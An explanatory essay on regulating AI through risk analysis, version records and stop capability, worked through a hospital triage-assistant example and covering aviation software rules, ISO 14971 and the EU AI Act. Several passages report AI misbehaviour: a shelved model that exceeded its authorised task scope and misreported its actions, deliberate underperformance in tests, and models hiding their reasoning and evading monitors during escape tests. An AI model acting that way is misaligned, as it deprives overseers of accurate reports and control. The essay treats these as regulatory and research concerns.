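# Regulating AI by risk analysis, version records, traceability and recall instead of engineering rules

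## What is regulated: results, management or engineering

Outcome-based regulation of artificial intelligence is a loose name for laws that place duties on AI developers without telling them how to build their products. One form requires developers to analyse the risks of their product, keep an exact record of every version, know which components went into each version and where they have gone, and be able to take the product offline. Developers still choose the training data, the design of the model and the safety techniques.

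The idea is attractive because AI methods change within months. In *Why regulating AI can be surprisingly straightforward, when teamed with eternal vigilance*, Tongia made a popular case for a similar approach. He argued that rules should be based on what AI does in use, that companies should be able to trace how an AI decision came about, and that they should build AI into their business in modules they can switch off without shutting down everything else. Whether "outcome" is the right word for the four duties depends on a distinction that scholars of regulation drew long before the AI debate.

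### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by whether they apply to a firm's planning, its actions or its outputs, which include harms and benefits to other people. A prescriptive rule, which the paper calls "technology-based", applies to actions, for example by requiring a particular part or step. A performance standard applies to outputs and lets the firm choose how to meet it. A management-based rule applies to planning. It requires the firm to identify hazards, decide on measures, monitor them and correct them when they fail, but leaves the content of the plan to the firm.

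Their food-safety example illustrates management-based regulation. Meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to adopt a scheme called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A plant must find the points in its process where it can remove or reduce a hazard, set a limit for each point, and decide how and how often to check it. When a reading falls outside the limit, the plant must find the cause and keep the affected meat off the market. Inspectors may read the plan and all the records and take their own samples, but the plant needs no approval in advance.

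Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based rules work comparatively well where firms differ a lot and regulators find outputs hard to measure. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) extends this conclusion to general-purpose AI.

### The four duties, and a triage assistant

Applying the distinction to AI requires a few terms. A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a short program that combines them with an input to compute an output. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Most users interact with a system, which is the model plus its standing instructions, filters, tools such as a search engine, and the ordinary software around them. The developer builds the model or the system, and the deployer puts it to use.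 EU law calls the developer that places it on the market the provider. If the model is hosted, the weights stay on the developer's computers and customers send their requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and has no control over the copies afterwards.

Suppose company A sells a triage assistant to 40 hospitals, which run 10,000 consultations a day, an average of 250 each. Patients arriving at the emergency department describe their symptoms to the assistant, which asks questions and suggests to the nurse how soon a doctor should see them. Company A has trained no model. Its software adds instructions to each conversation, sends it to a model that company B developed and hosts, and filters the reply. B is the developer of the model, A is the developer of the system, and the hospitals are the deployers. The most feared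 error is under-triage, such as rating a patient with a heart attack as able to wait.

Risk analysis fits the management-based pattern almost exactly. Company A has to list the ways its assistant can hurt a patient and decide what to do about each, and no official has written the list in advance.

Version records and traceability are harder to classify. Both are duties to hold information, which Coglianese and Lazer sort by purpose. If the purpose is to inform the public, disclosure is itself the goal, and a legislature can pursue it with any kind of rule. If the purpose is to make managers notice what their firm is doing to others, the duty is an elementary form of management-based rule. Records of versions and components mostly serve investigation and repair. If something goes wrong at one hospital, somebody has to find out which version gave the advice and which of the other 39 hospitals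 run the same one. This makes the duty to keep them closest to a management-based rule. A law can still prescribe the records in detail, including their format and how long a firm must keep them, without prescribing anything about the model.

Stop capability is a performance standard. If the law requires A to be able to end all consultations in the 40 hospitals within, say, 15 minutes, an inspector can time the shutdown, and A can choose how to achieve it. Coglianese and Lazer count such product tests as performance standards because the test stands in for a social result, in this case safety. This test is a rather loose proxy for safety, since the assistant can pass it even if it has misjudged many patients.

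Only one of the four duties sets a result, and that result is a feature of the product, not an amount of harm. A company could meet all four and still sell a bad triage assistant. "Management-based" would describe the regime as a whole more accurately.

### Aviation software, where the rules reach into the code

Airliner software illustrates the opposite approach. Its central document is DO-178C, published by the US standards body RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart EUROCAE. DO-178C sets objectives for planning, writing and testing software, describes activities that can meet them, and lists the evidence a developer should keep. It is formally voluntary. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as one acceptable means of compliance among possible others. A developer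 that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

How much work the developer has to do depends on how bad a failure would be. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) reproduce the scale in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. A catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and software that could cause one is level A. A hazardous failure must occur less than once in ten million hours (level B), and a major failure less than once in 100,000 hours (level C).

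These probabilities are performance standards, but nobody can test a program for a billion hours. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, add that the statistical quality measures used for physical devices do not apply to software. They consider this one reason the industry relies on structural coverage, a measure of how thoroughly the tests have exercised the code. Developers are judged on their method because no one can measure the result. DO-178C also requires them to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results, so that the program contains everything it should and no extra code.

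At level A the coverage measure is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For example, a line of code might release the thrust reversers if the wheels carry weight and the throttle is idle, or if the pilot has pressed an override. This line holds one decision and three conditions. Two tests can make the decision come out once as yes and once as no, but they may leave the override untested. Trying every combination takes 2³ = 8 tests. For each condition, MC/DC requires a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the decision flips. Four tests are enough here, and n independent conditions need at least n + 1. The tests add up in a real program. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites an industry survey in which many developers thought the requirement difficult and the cost exorbitant.

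Very little of this carries over to the model behind the triage assistant, which is a neural network. The program that runs it multiplies and adds numbers, and executes essentially the same lines whether the patient reports chest pain or a splinter. No line begins "if the patient has chest pain". Any difference in how the two cases are handled comes from the weights, which nobody wrote. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can yield 100% coverage. *DeepXplore* (2017) had already reported that ten randomly picked inputs executed every line of the code for every network in the experiment.

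*DeepXplore* offered a substitute, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above some threshold. It never passed 34% on the same ten inputs, so it can at least distinguish a sparse set of tests from a thorough one. But it is doubtful whether it finds faults. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes initial experiments with natural inputs that found no strong correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of inputs the network got wrong. According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), a few inputs are usually enough to reach high neuron coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that neuron coverage is weak evidence of anything because almost every test exercises almost every neuron, and behaviour changes with the size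 of the values.

Engineers can do much better in one special case, where a complete table of right answers already exists. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compressed the decision tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems into small networks that reproduce at least 97% of the entries. They then compared each network with its table at every point and stored the network's mistakes in a separate correction list, so that the network and list together are right at every point in the table. The method depends on having such a table, and nobody has one for everything a patient might type.

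For everything else, the aviation authorities have mostly limited where learned software may be used. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants quantified bounds on how well a network will perform on inputs it has not seen, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that for now EASA accepts no learned components at levels A and B. The industry's draft standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), also goes no higher than level C, and its drafters describe their approach as performance-based. EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, due for publication on 31 December 2026.

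The same draft allows only supervised learning that ends before the software enters service. This prescriptive engineering rule is sensible because a model that keeps learning in flight is no longer the model that was tested. The failure of code coverage for trained networks therefore does not show that every rule about method fails for them.

### Telling the kinds apart

A practical way to classify a rule is by the evidence an inspector would need to prove a breach. For a prescriptive rule, that evidence is the missing part or step. For a performance standard, it is a measurement. For a management-based rule, it is the firm's plan and the records of what the firm did with it. The table applies this test to the triage assistant.

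| Subject | Prescriptive rule | Performance standard | Management-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Filter the training data with method X | Show that the hazard is below level Y | Work out how under-triage can happen, choose measures, record the reasons |
| Monitoring | Run monitor M on every consultation | Detect 95% of under-triage within an hour | Decide what to monitor and how often, and act on the findings |
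| Stopping | Fit switch S to every server | End all consultations within 15 minutes | Write a plan for stopping and rehearse it |

An engineering rule such as "Filter the training data with method X" is easy to check but may have no effect on patients. It also determines, perhaps unintentionally, who must comply, because Company A has no access to Company B's training data and only B could follow the rule.

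The rule "Show that the hazard is below level Y" puts the patient first, but whether it is workable depends on Y. If Y is one dangerous under-triage in 100,000 consultations, about 36 patients a year could still be dangerously under-triaged. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no case in n consultations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n reaches about 3/p. Company A would therefore need about 300,000 consultations without a dangerous error, or 30 days of its traffic. Doctors would have to judge each consultation, and the system would have to stay unchanged throughout. If Y were one in ten million, the company would need 30 million consultations, which would take more than eight years. A performance standard is therefore workable for fairly common errors, but for very rare ones the regulator has to look for something else to inspect, as the aviation authorities did.

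Some rules are hard to classify. "Monitor every run" is a prescribed step because it sets how often to check, which HACCP leaves to the plant. A lawyer might still take it for a management duty, since it names no technology. In practice, it may also dictate the technology. If a nurse needs two minutes to review a consultation, reviewing 10,000 a day takes 333 hours, the full shifts of about 42 people, so the rule effectively requires an automated monitor. A requirement to catch a stated share of dangerous answers would leave A free to review a sample closely or to redesign the questions.

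### The EU AI Act and its dates

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains rules of every kind. It bans some practices, requires providers to mark certain AI-generated content, and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit assessment and emergency patient triage. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws in Annex I and needs an outside conformity assessment, such as a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. General-purpose models, which can serve many tasks, have their own chapter. Their providers must give documentation to the authorities and to companies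 that build on the model, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Company B would come under that chapter, company A under the high-risk rules, and the hospitals under the lighter duties of deployers.

The Act rarely names a technique. It leaves the detail to harmonised standards, and a provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, an arrangement similar to the one for DO-178C. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late arrival of these standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies as the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and it postpones the high-risk rules. This suggests that many companies want an accepted way of reaching the goal set out for them, as well as the goal itself.

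The Omnibus also added a prohibition that combines a banned result with examples of methods for preventing it. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A system with another purpose is also covered if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble gives data cleaning, refusal training and output filters as examples of safeguards, and a provider may choose among them. To be adequate, the chosen measures must demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also match the state of the art, so they are judged partly against current engineering practice.

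The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates. The Omnibus moved the two for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement begins, including for general-purpose models |
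| 2 December 2026 | New prohibition on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; older systems must mark synthetic content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems under Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems under Annex I (previously 2 August 2027) |

The triage assistant may well fall under both annexes, as an emergency triage system and as a medical device. In that case, the Omnibus directs company A to the conformity procedure of the medical device rules. The Omnibus sets no separate date for a system under both annexes, so company A would be prudent to prepare for December 2027.

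A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect for it is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Company A often rewrites its instructions, and B updates the model on its own schedule. The high-risk rules may apply to the assistant only if one of those edits counts as a significant change.

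## Risk analysis as a legal duty

Medical device makers have worked through risks in a fixed order for decades, and the EU's rules for AI keep much of that order. The order comes from ISO 14971, an international standard now in its third edition. The standard is voluntary, but EU device law requires a risk management system, and most manufacturers use the standard to show that they have one. ISO (2019) notes that the process also suits products that count as medical devices in some jurisdictions but not others, as is common for software.

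In medical device risk management, a hazard is anything that could cause harm. Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971* quotes a definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* gives the example of a sharp edge inside a welded case, which is a hazard but poses hardly any risk because nobody can touch it.

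### From intended use to monitoring

Company A starts by writing down the intended use of its triage assistant. The assistant is for adults who walk into an emergency department, and a nurse makes the final decision. The company also has to consider likely misuse, such as a tired nurse accepting every suggestion without reading it, or a hospital putting the assistant on its website for people at home.

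The next step is to identify the hazards and the chains of events that lead from them to harm. The main hazard is under-triage. In one chain, a man having a heart attack describes the pressure in his chest as indigestion. The assistant does not ask whether the pain spreads to his arm, and rates him as able to wait. The nurse has a full waiting room and accepts the rating. A doctor sees the man three hours later, and by then part of his heart muscle has died. Writing out the chain is useful because A can break it at any link, for instance by adding the question about the arm.

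Then A estimates how often this happens. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 daily consultations are urgent, or 200 patients. If the assistant rates 1% of them as able to wait, it misses 2 patients a day, and if it rates 3% that way, it misses 6. Suppose also that nurses overrule half of the wrong ratings, and that one in twenty of the patients who do wait too long suffers lasting damage.

| | Miss rate 1% | Miss rate 3% |
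|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients missed per day, all 40 hospitals | 2 | 6 |
| Urgent patients missed per year | 730 | 2,190 |
| Average time between misses at one hospital | 20 days | about 7 days |
| Patients with lasting damage per year | about 18 | about 55 |

Company A can measure the miss rate before release, but this takes more test cases than one might expect. If the true miss rate is 3%, a test with 100 urgent cases has about a one in five chance of showing at most one miss, which would put the measured rate at 1% or lower. The other two assumptions are harder to check because they depend on what happens in hospitals that A does not run.

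Manufacturers usually rate severity on a short scale, from brief discomfort to death. A missed heart attack belongs near the top, and a sprained ankle rated as urgent belongs near the bottom. Company A compares each combination of probability and severity with the criteria it set in its plan at the start. If a risk fails the criteria, A needs a control. Under ISO 14971, safer design is the preferred control, followed by protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. The manufacturer has to check that each control works and creates no new risk.

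Changes to a triage system can easily create new risks. Suppose a more cautious setting cuts the miss rate from 3% to 1% but also wrongly rates 5% of the 9,800 non-urgent patients as urgent. Each day, the system would miss four fewer urgent patients but raise 490 false alarms, about 12 in each hospital, and each false alarm would push someone else back in the queue.

Some risk always remains, and if it still exceeds the criteria and A cannot practicably reduce it further, A must weigh it against the medical benefit. According to Mitigon's *ISO 14971:2019*, the 2019 edition describes this step in more detail than its predecessor. The last step continues after release. SAI Global's *Understanding the Medical Device Risk Management Standard ISO 14971:2019* divides it into collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it. Collecting matters most for the triage assistant, because a hospital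 with one miss every 20 days may attribute it to bad luck. Only A can see the pattern across all 40 hospitals, provided they report how their patients fared.

### Are two missed patients a day acceptable?

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, according to ISO's summary, does not specify acceptable levels.

Company A could compare the assistant with nurses working alone. If the nurses miss 3% of urgent patients, an assistant that brings the rate down to 1% means four fewer missed patients a day. If they miss 0.5%, the same assistant means one more. Even a favourable average can hide a much higher miss rate in one group. Suppose 20 of the 200 urgent patients describe their symptoms in a second language, and one of the two daily misses is among them. Their miss rate is 5%, while the rate for the other 180 is about 0.6%. The average is still 1%,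 but a hospital could reasonably refuse the product on those figures.

Under ISO 14971, the company that wants to sell a medical device is the first to decide how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. For all but the lowest-risk devices, EU law normally requires an outside body to examine the company's file before the device goes on sale, and that body can object to the criteria.

### Article 9: the same steps for high-risk systems

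Article 9 of the AI Act turns the steps into duties for the provider of a high-risk system, here company A. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, revise the analysis with data from the market, and adopt measures. The ranking of measures in the European Commission's *Article 9* is similar to the one device makers use. Providers should first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control what they cannot eliminate, and then inform and, where appropriate, train the deployers.

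The most obvious change is a broader definition of harm. Article 9 covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so A must analyse the 5% miss rate among second-language speakers as a possible case of discrimination, even if the overall rate is excellent. Providers must also consider whether their system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The broader definition is awkward to apply because a severity scale that runs from discomfort to death has no obvious place for unequal treatment.

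Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a hospital halves its nursing staff because it now has an assistant, it creates a serious risk, but A's duty covers that risk only as far as A can design for it or warn about it. The article has no separate step for weighing benefits. It requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider makes that judgment in the first instance, although the article's wording doesn't specify who judges or whether a benefit to other patients may count.

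Article 9 is firmer on testing. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. Company A therefore cannot run the test, find a miss rate of 3% and then set 3% as the target. A provider that already follows a risk process under another EU law may build the Article 9 duties into it, so A should not need a second file.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

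Company B's duties come from Article 55, which applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If B's model is above that threshold, B must evaluate the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The practical details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to providers under Article 55, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, though the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence. Before release, a signatory must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable.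 If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process.

Every signatory has to analyse four risks and look for others: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and loss of human control over the model. Under-triage is not on the list and would probably not qualify as a systemic risk, which has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A's and B's files will therefore have little in common. B has to consider how others may foreseeably build its model into their systems, but the risk of a missed heart attack remains largely A's responsibility.

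For each risk, B writes scenarios, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The testing rules are the most demanding. Because a weak result can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the relevant attackers would. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless B can show that it is no riskier than an accepted model or B cannot find anyone qualified.

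The criteria for acceptance differ most from the triage calculation. Company A counts missed patients, but Company B has no comparable count of catastrophes, so it defines risk tiers as increasing levels of measurable ability. For cyberattacks, a model at a low tier might explain published techniques, while one at a high tier might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended networks without help. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached. B must also add a safety margin for abilities its tests missed, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that users may get around.

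A signatory may not proceed with development, release or use until the risks are acceptable. It is less clear whether the Act itself covers models that a company uses only internally. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may. This matters in practice because OpenAI found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

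### The argument for release

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and defence use the term safety case for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The Code's chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, never uses the term, but it requires something very close. Before release, the provider must write a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the provider must update the report.

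The second list makes the document more than a certificate. Suppose B argues that its model cannot help with a serious cyberattack because it failed every relevant test. That argument would fail if somebody found a better way of prompting the model, or if B gave it new tools. B would then need a different argument, for example that the model has the ability but that filters, account checks and monitoring prevent its misuse. This is harder to argue, because it depends on every safeguard withstanding people who are trying to defeat it.

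OpenAI went through a change of this kind in the summer of 2026. In August the company told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level and describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Reaching a tier, even Critical, changes what the developer has to show but does not ban the model, so the outcome depends on how good the safeguards are.

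### Risks without a track record

The triage calculation works because urgent patients arrive every day. There have been no AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a rate, and their absence so far is weak evidence about the risk from a model released last week.

Older industries faced a similar problem. BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* links the rise of structured methods, such as fault tree analysis, to the growth of aviation and aerospace and to worries about nuclear power. Fault tree analysis estimates the probability of a rare accident by splitting it into more common failures and multiplying their probabilities. This can work for valves and pumps because they fail often enough to measure and their failures aren't deliberate.

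An attack with an AI model lacks both properties. Suppose it succeeds only if somebody gets past the model's safeguards (1 in 10), the model's instructions are good enough (1 in 10), and the attacker carries them out (1 in 100). Multiplying these guesses gives 1 in 10,000, but if each is ten times too low, the answer is 1 in 10. A thousandfold range is too wide to base a decision on, and a determined attacker will look for the path where the guesses were most optimistic.

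The Code deals with this by not requiring a number. An estimate may be a score such as "moderate" or a cell in a grid of likelihood and impact, and the tiers let a provider act on what a model can do before anyone has used it to do harm. The preamble also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. This seems sensible, but it gives up the main attraction of risk analysis, which is that estimates can be checked against events. The hospitals can find out within weeks if company A promises a 1% miss rate and delivers 3%, but if company B rates a catastrophe as "unlikely" and none happens, nobody can tell from that whether B was right.

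### Thresholds that developers write themselves

The Code lets the provider set the tiers and the acceptable level of risk. A firm under commercial pressure could set them so that its next model passes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that tolerance for risk may vary, but says the provider has to set its criteria beforehand so that it cannot loosen them when deciding whether to release a model.

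This reply is only partly convincing. Under the Code, a company must confirm its safety framework, the document that contains the tiers, at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. By then it will usually have a good idea of how the model performs. It may also revise the framework later, including the thresholds, but it must give each revision a version number and an explanation and send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days, so it cannot easily hide a change. Some US states require large developers to publish their frameworks, which lets the public see the thresholds.

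A developer's own tests sometimes stop a release, even when they measure something other than the abilities used to define the tiers. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety. It was due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex from October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026) describes them in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*: one concerned staying within the authorised scope of a task, and the other concerned reporting the actions it had taken. A triage assistant with both faults might alter a patient's record when it was only supposed to suggest an urgency, and then leave the change out of its report.

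OpenAI gave up a planned product because of test results, with no known accident involving that model. Risk analysis is supposed to lead to decisions like this. The tests concerned how the model tends to behave, whereas the Code requires tiers based on what a model is able to do and makes including its tendencies optional. Comparing a model with the previous one does not require estimating the risk of catastrophe, which avoids some of the difficulty of analyzing rare events. But it makes the previous model the standard, whether or not that model was safe enough.

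The Code contains a similar shortcut. A provider may skip parts of the process for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A model on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full process, if the provider knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The newest models are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so the shortcut should mostly help developers of weaker models.

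The cancelled release is weaker evidence for a legal duty. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for what looked like a unilateral decision, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A competitor with the same results and less cash might have released the model. Aviation shows that public authorities can make such decisions, since they, not the manufacturers, set the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure. An AI regulator could likewise set the tolerable miss rate for triage. For cyberattacks or loss of control, it would first need a quantity to limit, and developers currently know the most about what their tests can measure.

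### Models that are harder to watch

Both the ISO process and the Code assume that a company will notice when its analysis turns out to be wrong. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, noticing increasingly means having a second model read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons towards an answer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) uses pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make this monitoring possible. Many are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

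*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that recent models more often solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control, when asked, what their reasoning shows. They also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions when testers told them to break out of weak simulated enclosures.

This damages the analysis because monitoring after release will catch fewer errors and tests before release become harder to interpret. A clean test result may mean that the model behaved well or that the monitor missed something. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

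The Code provides for this problem. The safety margin has to allow for safeguards that somebody, or the model itself, may subvert, and one of the Code's examples of what a provider should report to the AI Office is a chain of thought that humans find harder to read. Providers therefore still have a duty to analyse the risk. A company that takes this duty seriously should respond to worse monitoring with a larger margin, and sometimes by not releasing the model, but the Code gives no formula for how much larger the margin should be. A provider could describe the problem accurately in its report and leave the margin unchanged.

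### The choice to build at all

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, makes a more basic complaint in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*: risk regulation brings "policy baggage", meaning problems already known from other fields where governments have used it. She grants that it has clear advantages over lawsuits, since AI can harm many people at once, often through causes that a claimant cannot prove, and some of the harm has not happened yet.

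When lawmakers require companies to find and reduce the risks of a system, they have already accepted that the companies will build it, though this decision usually goes unnoticed. Kaminski uses Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" for the habit of trying to improve a technology without asking whether anyone should use it. Kaminski also criticises the narrow reliance on impact assessments, in which a company describes the likely effects of its own system, and wants regulators to use a broader set of tools.

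This charge applies only partly to the AI Act. The Act bans some uses however well a company manages the risks, and the Code requires signatories to hold back a model if they cannot make its risks acceptable. The charge applies more strongly to Article 9. Company A begins its analysis with the intended use, so it assumes from the start that a hospital should let software question its emergency patients. The obvious alternative, hiring more triage nurses, is not in A's file because it is not something A sells. The analysis also provides no remedy for the 18 or so patients a year who suffer lasting damage at a miss rate of 1%. If A has judged that risk acceptable and the authorities agree, the harm to these patients counts as part of the remaining risk, and they will have to rely on liability law for compensation.

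## What counts as a version, and what a change record must show

A risk analysis describes a product as it was when the company tested it. If company A measures a miss rate of 1% in March and rewrites the assistant's instructions in April, the miss rate may have changed. Anyone relying on the analysis needs a way to tell whether the assistant in the hospitals is still the one A tested.

A version is one fixed, identifiable state of everything that affects how a system behaves. Software version numbers usually refer to the code, but much of what determines an AI system's behaviour lies outside it.

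### What a hash can fix

The usual tool for identifying a file is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a public formula computes from the file's contents. A common formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one comma produces a different string, and with 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, two different files will practically never share one by accident. If A records the hash of its instructions today, an inspector can recompute it in a year to check whether the file has changed, without knowing anything about triage.

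This works for some parts of the triage assistant and not for others.

| Part | Example of a change | What a hash can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | B retrains the model | The whole file, but only B has it |
| System instructions | A tells the assistant to ask fewer questions | The whole file |
| Filter | A shortens long replies | The whole file |
| Sampling settings | A makes the choice of words more random | The settings, but not the words that come out |
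| Tools | A hospital's records system returns data in a new format | A's code for calling the tool, but not the outside system |
| Retrieved documents | A hospital revises its chest pain guideline | A stored copy, but not a live page |
| Serving software | B moves the model to different chips | The program files, but only B has them |

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random, a step called sampling. The same version can therefore rate the same patient as urgent on one try and non-urgent on the next. Fixing the version at best keeps the probabilities the same, so a comparison of two versions has to use rates over many cases.

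A hash also doesn't show how big a change is. Correcting a typing error and deleting the line "always ask about chest pain" both produce a new string, and nothing in the strings shows which change is more serious.

### A manifest for release 3.2

A version manifest lists each part of a release with its hash or setting. Suppose A wants fewer false alarms and issues release 3.2, which changes only the instructions and the filter. The manifest could look like this, with the hashes cut to six characters.

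| Entry | Release 3.1 | Release 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | B's snapshot of 1 February, as B declares it | Unchanged |
| System instructions | 7c41e9 | **d20b5f** |
| Filter | 3fa886 | **91ce07** |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2 | Unchanged |
| Tools | Records lookup, 58d1b3 | Unchanged |
| Retrieved documents | Triage guideline, e6092a | Unchanged |
| Serving software | A's part 0b77d4, B's part unknown | A's part unchanged |
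| Misses in 2,000 urgent test cases | 20 (1%) | 60 (3%), measured after release |

Company A can then hash the manifest itself and attach that one string to the log of every consultation.

In this example, A checked only false alarms before release and found that they had fallen. The hospitals now miss six urgent patients a day instead of two. When they complain, A uses the manifest to narrow the search to the two files that changed and anything whose exact version A could not record with a hash. To find the cause, A runs the test cases through all four combinations of the old and new versions of the two files.

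| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 1% | 1% |
| New instructions | 1% | 3% |

The new instructions tell the assistant to explain itself first and put warnings at the end, and the new filter cuts off long replies. Neither change does harm alone, but together they remove the warnings from long replies. Testing every combination of two changes takes A four runs, but ten changes would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is a good reason to make few changes at a time.

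A manifest describes the system in one state, so A also needs a record of each change. A useful change record includes the reason for the change, the tests A ran on both releases and their results, any objections from staff, who approved the change, and when each hospital switched. It should also confirm that A has kept the old release in working order, since going back to it may be the fastest way to stop harm.

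### A hosted model under an unchanged name

Company A has to trust B that the first line of the manifest is accurate. If B changes the model but keeps its name, A's hashes stay the same even though the assistant's behaviour changes.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two models behind ChatGPT. When they asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. It gave an opinion on 97.6% of survey questions in March and on 22.1% in June. Its accuracy on US medical licensing exam questions changed much less, from 86.6% to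 82.1%.

Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed. Random sampling explains little of this change. When Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice, 2.8% of the answers differed between runs for March and 7.0% for June.

It is less clear that GPT-4 had become worse. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the first edition of the paper had used 500 numbers, all prime. They tried 500 composite numbers without small factors and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite, so neither was really doing the arithmetic.
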